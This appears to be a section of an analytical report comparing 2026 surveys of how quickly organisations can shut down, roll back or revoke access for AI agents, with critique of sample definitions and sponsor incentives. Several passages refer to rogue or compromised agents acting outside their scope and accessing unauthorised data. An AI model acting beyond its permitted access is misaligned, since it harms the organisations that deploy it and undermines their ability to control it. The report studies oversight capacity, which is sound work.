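Regular testing seems to be uncommon. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, received more than 3,400 responses to its 2026 poll. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had such a process.

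ISACA (2026) released the first results in March, including how quickly respondents said they could halt an AI system. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI security, so it has some interest in showing a gap. Most of the other sponsors sell the controls that their surveys find missing. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, and Kiteworks, which followed its 2025 survey with the *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), sells data controls. Three more publications come from companies that sell protection or login systems for agents: Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026).

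The sample size for Cequence comes from Lagonsin (2026), in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*.

| Survey | Date and sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Released March 2026; over 3,400 professionals worldwide | How quickly respondents could halt an AI system after a security incident | 32% within 60 minutes; 7% longer; 56% didn't know |
| Gravitee | October 2026; 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the US and 300 in the UK | Organisations that can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% |
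| Kiteworks | Published December 2025; 225 security, IT and risk leaders | Organisations without a kill switch | 60%; 34% planned one |
| Kiteworks | Second quarter of 2026; 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Organisations with a formally deployed kill switch | 30% |
| Cequence Security | Published August 2026; 202 IT and security leaders | Time to detect and contain an action outside an agent's scope | 32% within minutes, automatically; 55% need hours and manual steps |
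| Okta | 2026; companies at different levels of maturity | Companies that can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes | 26% |
| Akeyless | Published May 2026; 400 IT and security leaders in the US and UK | Average time to deal with a compromised agent | 14 hours to detect; nearly a week to contain and remediate |

These figures are not comparable because halting a system, revoking its access and having a kill switch are different things. Akeyless' figure of a week also includes time for repairs. Okta's figure for revoking access is 26% within minutes, while Gravitee's is 6% within an hour. These could not both be true of the same companies if the two surveys defined revoking access the same way. Gravitee doesn't specify in its announcement whether it means revoking one key or every path to access, and a company that can cancel one key in a minute may need a day to cancel them all.

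ISACA's finding that 56% didn't know how fast their company could halt an AI system also depends on who answered, since an auditor may not know even if the company's engineers do. The figure is therefore evidence of poor communication more than of missing controls, though the difference would matter less at night if the staff on call didn't know either. Uncertainty was slightly greater in Europe, where ISACA (2026) found that 59% didn't know and 21% expected to halt a system within half an hour.

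Kiteworks' figure of 30% with a kill switch is a share of all 459 respondents, but only 64% had deployed AI in production. If every kill switch belonged to one of those organisations, about 47% of them had one. Kiteworks compares the 70% without a kill switch in this survey with 60% in the earlier one, but the surveys used different samples, so the increase is not evidence that companies removed any. The later report also gives both 50% and 73% as the share of organisations unable to produce a complete audit record within one business day.

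Another widely repeated figure is that 35% of organisations can't shut down a rogue agent. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, attributes it to an April and May 2026 survey by the AI company Writer and describes the survey's methodology as unverified. Wondrasek treats Kiteworks' 60% as corroboration, but a company without a kill switch may still be able to stop an agent by revoking its keys. The 35% is not a sound basis for a decision unless the reader knows who answered the survey and what Writer asked.

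All these surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations, and confidence is a poor guide to practice. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access necessary. IT Brew reports a similar gap in a survey by the monitoring company WanAware. Nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed were confident of finding rogue agents, but just 26% expected to know within minutes what effect those agents had had.

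### What a rollback says about a company

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had deployed AI agents to communicate with customers said they had been forced to shut one down or roll it back. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes the sample as 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, surveyed in January 2026 at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel recruited them, and the survey excluded organisations that neither used nor planned to use AI for customer communication.

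University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* applies Sinch's 74% figure to enterprises in general, but only 62% of respondents had agents in production. If Sinch calculated the 74% from that group alone, about 46% of the whole sample had rolled back an agent.

Among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature, the rollback rate was 81%. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues in Sinch's own article that governance can't be the fix, because if it were, the most mature teams would roll back less. In the University of Georgia article, he says their higher rates reflect "better monitoring and control, not weaker performance".

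The survey can't show which explanation is right. Suppose two companies each have ten serious faults. One notices nine and rolls back nine times, while the other notices three and leaves seven running, so the first has more rollbacks but less harm. But a third company might have 30 faults because it tests badly, notice all of them, and roll back 30 times. A mature company may also have built its guardrails because of an earlier rollback.

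Sinch counts organisations with at least one rollback, so companies with more agents are also more likely to be counted. If each agent has a 10% chance of needing a rollback, a company with three agents has a 27% chance of at least one, and a company with 13 has a 75% chance. The rate also depends on who answers, with 77% of technical leaders reporting a rollback compared with 69% of business leaders. The North American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* reports a lower rate of 63% and describes the region as deploying with the most success, although fewer rollbacks could also mean that companies there notice fewer faults.

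A survey could tell failure from competence only if it recorded how many agents each company ran, how long each fault lasted and how much harm it did before the rollback. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success better than anything else it measured. This correlation between respondents' opinions does not show that better infrastructure would prevent rollbacks.

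### Whether drills make companies faster

None of these surveys compares companies that run drills or keep an inventory with companies that don't. ISACA asked about both regular testing and the time needed to halt a system, but it didn't report in its announcements whether the 12% who test were faster.

Okta's data comes closest to showing whether practice helps companies stop a rogue agent. Half of the companies it classes as advanced could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all companies. Among those it classes as reactive, 18% couldn't identify or stop rogue AI at all. But advanced companies may differ in other ways, such as having newer systems or more staff, and nobody timed how long they took to revoke access.

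A large company could run a better comparison itself. It could randomly assign half of its business units to hold quarterly drills for a year, then give every unit the same unannounced drill and count the residual actions. The other units would still need basic stop controls during that year and could start regular drills afterward.
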